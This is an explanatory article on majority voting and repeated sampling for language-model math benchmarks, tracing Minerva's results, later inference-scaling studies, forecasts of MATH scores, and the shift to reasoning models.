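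Hand-checking of newer models supports this. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that false positives become more common on harder benchmarks and that drawing more samples does not get rid of them. On AIME, a hard American competition, pass@k had a higher false-positive rate than submitting the solution that a separate scoring model rates highest. Its lead in accuracy over that method was smaller under human grading than under automatic grading.

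### Choosing by likelihood

The Minerva team also tried submitting the sampled solution to which the model assigned the highest probability. With the 62B model, this method scored 23.8% on MATH, compared with 42.0% for majority voting.

The two methods use different probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each complete solution, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. The probability of an answer is the sum over all the solutions that lead to it:

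$$p(a) = \sum_{r} p(r, a),$$

where $r$ stands for the reasoning. A correct answer may be reachable by many different lines of reasoning, each improbable by itself. Voting estimates the whole sum, whereas choosing by likelihood looks for the largest single term. That term may belong to a short solution that skips the difficult step, since every extra token lowers the product.

A single sample scored 21.8%, and pass@256 was 84.5%. Voting closed about a third of that gap, and likelihood closed about 3%. A method that could reliably pick the correct answer whenever it was among the five most common would have scored 64.9%.

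## Later experiments and forecasts

### Larger samples and other models

The Minerva team drew at most 256 samples per question. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 128 random MATH questions. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key. One was a plain majority vote. The other two used a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, either to pick the best-rated sample or to weight the votes. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. On 128 questions, that is about one more correct answer, compared with about 20 more for pass@k.

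Brown and colleagues' results agree closely with Minerva's. All three of their selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples, and Minerva's majority vote on MATH was within 3% of its limit by 64 samples. Their new finding is that a reward model did no better than majority voting, though they tried only one, a general-purpose model.

Some of the extra coverage probably comes from lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gets 0.27% of MATH questions right with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which a weak model will eventually guess. But Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to GSM8K questions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. GSM8K is the easier benchmark, so this doesn't contradict the Minerva team's estimate of roughly 30% false positives among rare correct answers on MATH.

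When a program can check each attempt, higher coverage directly raises the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, Brown and colleagues raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

Minerva's results left open whether a small model with many samples can beat a larger one using the same compute. *Inference Scaling Laws* tests this with the two Llemma models. The 7B model did better than the 34B model at equal compute until it had used about 128 samples, which took as much compute as about 26 samples from the 34B model. Beyond that point, the 7B model's accuracy had levelled off and the 34B model did better. The paper's main comparisons use a reward model to weight votes or pick the best sample, so with plain voting the 34B model might overtake the 7B model at a different point.

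With majority voting, Llemma 7B did better against Llemma 34B than Minerva 8B did against Minerva 62B. This may be because the two Llemma models were closer in single-answer accuracy. Going from 7B to 34B raised Llemma's log-odds on MATH by only 0.42, a gap voting can easily close, while going from 8B to 62B raised Minerva's by 0.84.

Also in 2024, Snell and colleagues compared several ways of using inference-time compute and found that a small model could beat one 14 times its size at matched compute, but only on questions where the small model already had some success. The better model size also depends on the task. At a fixed compute budget, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage on MATH from Llama's 8B version than from its 70B version, but the 70B version was almost always better on programming contests.

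Results also depend on how a program uses its samples. *Inference Scaling Laws* introduces a search method that rates partial solutions and continues the promising ones more often. Llemma 7B using this method beat Llemma 34B using ordinary majority voting at every compute budget tested.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

In August 2026 Utkarsh Bahuguna published *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a test on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark with four options per question. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models at temperature 0.7. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample:

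| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question, in points | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question, in points | 66 | 70 |

Voting therefore lowered accuracy on most questions but raised it overall. Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and fixed the thresholds before analysing the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

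These high rates follow largely from the low scores. A vote that is right on 36.9% of questions is wrong on the other 63.1%, and on nearly all of those a single sample had some chance of being right, so voting lowered expected accuracy. Minerva would show the same pattern, because on about 41% of MATH questions the 62B model produced the correct answer but the vote selected a different one. Voting must therefore have lowered expected accuracy on roughly that share of questions while raising the overall score.

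The main disagreement is over how much voting helps on average. Bahuguna's models gained only 2.7 and 4.0 points. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so errors can't spread across as many answers as they do on MATH. Another is that the questions were very hard for these models, since Llama's single-sample score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

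Bahuguna tried to limit voting to questions where it was likely to help. The method drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted among 64 samples. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, almost the same as always voting, with about a third fewer samples. Accuracy did not improve because agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Even among the questions with the strongest agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%.

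Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, looked for ways to improve the vote itself. The study used the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3), which allowed five hours on one chip for 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The main model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts per problem and could run Python code. The program gave somewhat more weight to confident attempts and stopped early once four agreed. Across 21 runs, it scored 39.3 out of 50 on average and 42 at best.

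Nitarach thought that attempts following different strategies would make different mistakes. Some prompts instructed the model to start with small cases, others to work backwards or to classify the problem first. Three mixtures of these prompts, each run once, scored 40, 40 and 38. Repeated runs of the unchanged system had a standard deviation of 1.7, so these scores don't show whether the prompts helped or hurt. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, lowered the average score to 31.0.

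The study's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, but the calculation behind this is faulty. For a problem with $v$ correct attempts out of $N$, Nitarach sets $\hat{p} = v/N$ and estimates the correlation as

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat{p}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}.$$

The first term in the numerator equals $\hat{p}^2 - \hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(N-1)$, so the formula reduces to $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. All 19 reported correlations are negative for this reason, and they provide no information about the model.

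The conclusion may still be right, because Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between samples of the same MATH question after accounting for its difficulty. If samples are already independent, varying the prompts can improve a large vote only by changing which answer is most common.

As with Minerva, gpt-oss-120b could solve more problems than majority voting answered correctly. The competition's organisers put its pass@20 at about 45.5 out of 50 on their private problem set, and its pass@100 at about 49. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers being outvoted, but some of it must come from comparing 20 attempts with eight, since the extra attempts solve problems that the first eight miss.

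Voting among different models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not fully explain the vote's lower score, since counting weak and strong models equally would also put it at a disadvantage.

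### Forecasts of MATH scores

In August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of future scores through the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, the day Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%.

Voting accounts for less than half of the 37.6 points by which Minerva's score exceeded the forecast, adding 16.7 points. The greedy score of 33.6% was also far above what the forecasters expected, since they had thought even 20% very unlikely. It already exceeded their 2024 forecast of 31%, and voting brought the score close to their 2025 forecast of 52%.

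Steinhardt used Minerva's voting data to make his own forecast for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022. His list of the easiest ways to raise the score began with a better method than majority voting. He found it "easy to imagine" that this would add 8 points and thought it could add up to 25, the difference between the 62B model's 43% with voting and its pass@256 of 68% after the correction for false positives. He guessed that more training on mathematics would add about 5 points and better prompting 3 to 5. His median forecast was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

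The outcome was 69.6%, slightly below his median. It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, and like Minerva's 50.3%, it is a majority-voting score. They drew 1,860 samples per question from a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics, and tested it on 500 MATH questions. They used far more samples than Minerva did, but voting levels off early, so most of the rise must have come from the better model. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt attributes about 11 points to GPT-4's size and training and 8 to its training on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and subtracts 1 because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva.

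Lightman and colleagues also produced the better selection method that Steinhardt had hoped for. They trained a reward model to rate each step of a solution. Choosing the highest-rated of the 1,860 samples scored 78.2%, which is 8.6 points more than voting. That gain is close to the one Steinhardt had found easy to imagine. He did not count this result towards the forecast because the training used data that the question's rules excluded.

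Minerva's result also affected other forecasters. In a 2022 tournament organised by Karger and colleagues, generalist forecasters with strong track records initially gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. Steinhardt attributes this low estimate to their failure to anticipate Minerva. One participant compared the 50.3% score with the predicted 12.7% and took the gap as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The comment was about the total score, so it doesn't show that voting in particular changed anyone's expectations.

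### Inference-time compute

In July 2023 the research institute Epoch AI published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), a general analysis of how far inference compute can replace training compute. It estimated that repeated sampling with filtering can save one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for about 1.5 orders of magnitude more at inference. By this estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match the original if it used about 32 times as much for each answer.

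This estimate is based on the program-writing system AlphaCode, not on Minerva's results. AlphaCode can filter its samples by running each program on example tests, which is more informative than counting answers. Epoch's report gives a much higher figure for tasks where checking a solution takes little compute: up to six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute.

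Minerva's scores are roughly consistent with the 1.5 figure for the step from 62B to 540B parameters, but not for the step from 8B to 62B. If training compute is proportional to parameters, the 62B model took a little more than a tenth of the 540B model's training compute. A 62B majority vote using about 30 times the compute of a single 540B answer was more than enough to match that answer's accuracy. An 8B vote fell short of a single 62B answer even with about 35 times the compute.

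Since 2024, AI companies have increasingly spent inference-time compute on longer single answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's chart showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rises with the compute used per question. Minerva could write up to 512 tokens per solution, while Nitarach allowed each attempt a context of 65,536 tokens, 128 times as many.

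Majority voting only identifies the final answer that is already most likely, because the samples are independent and a mistake in one has no effect on the next. Extra tokens within a single long answer can change which final answer is most likely, because the model can use them to check earlier steps, detect an error and try another method.

The two approaches can be combined, and developers sometimes report the score from a vote among 64 long answers alongside the score for a single answer. Nitarach's study reports both kinds of score for gpt-oss-120b, using a vote among up to eight attempts. The model's accuracy was 69% per attempt, equivalent to 34.5 problems out of 50, and it averaged 39.3 with voting. If the 69% applies to the same problems, voting added nearly 10 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that already reasons at length.

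When total time is fixed, however, more attempts leave less time for each. Nitarach raised the number of attempts by gpt-oss-20b from eight to 32 without extending the five-hour limit. Accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%, and the score fell from an average of 31.0 to 26.

Longer answers seem to substitute for training compute at a similar rate to repeated sampling. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on GPQA Diamond. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach 70%, instead of 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

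There is much stronger evidence that Minerva influenced voting experiments than that it influenced reasoning models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* and *Inference Scaling Laws* both cite Minerva when they discuss majority voting, and Steinhardt used its data in his forecast. On the tradeoff between training and inference compute, Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate and a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. Reasoning models, like Minerva's voting, use more compute per question, but that similarity alone doesn't show that Minerva's voting led to them.

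MATH is now too easy to measure further progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 scored 97.3% on 500 MATH questions without voting. GPT-4 had needed a vote among 1,860 samples to reach 69.6% on the same questions. R1's score leaves at most 2.7 points for voting to add. By September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks, useful comparisons relied on harder tests.
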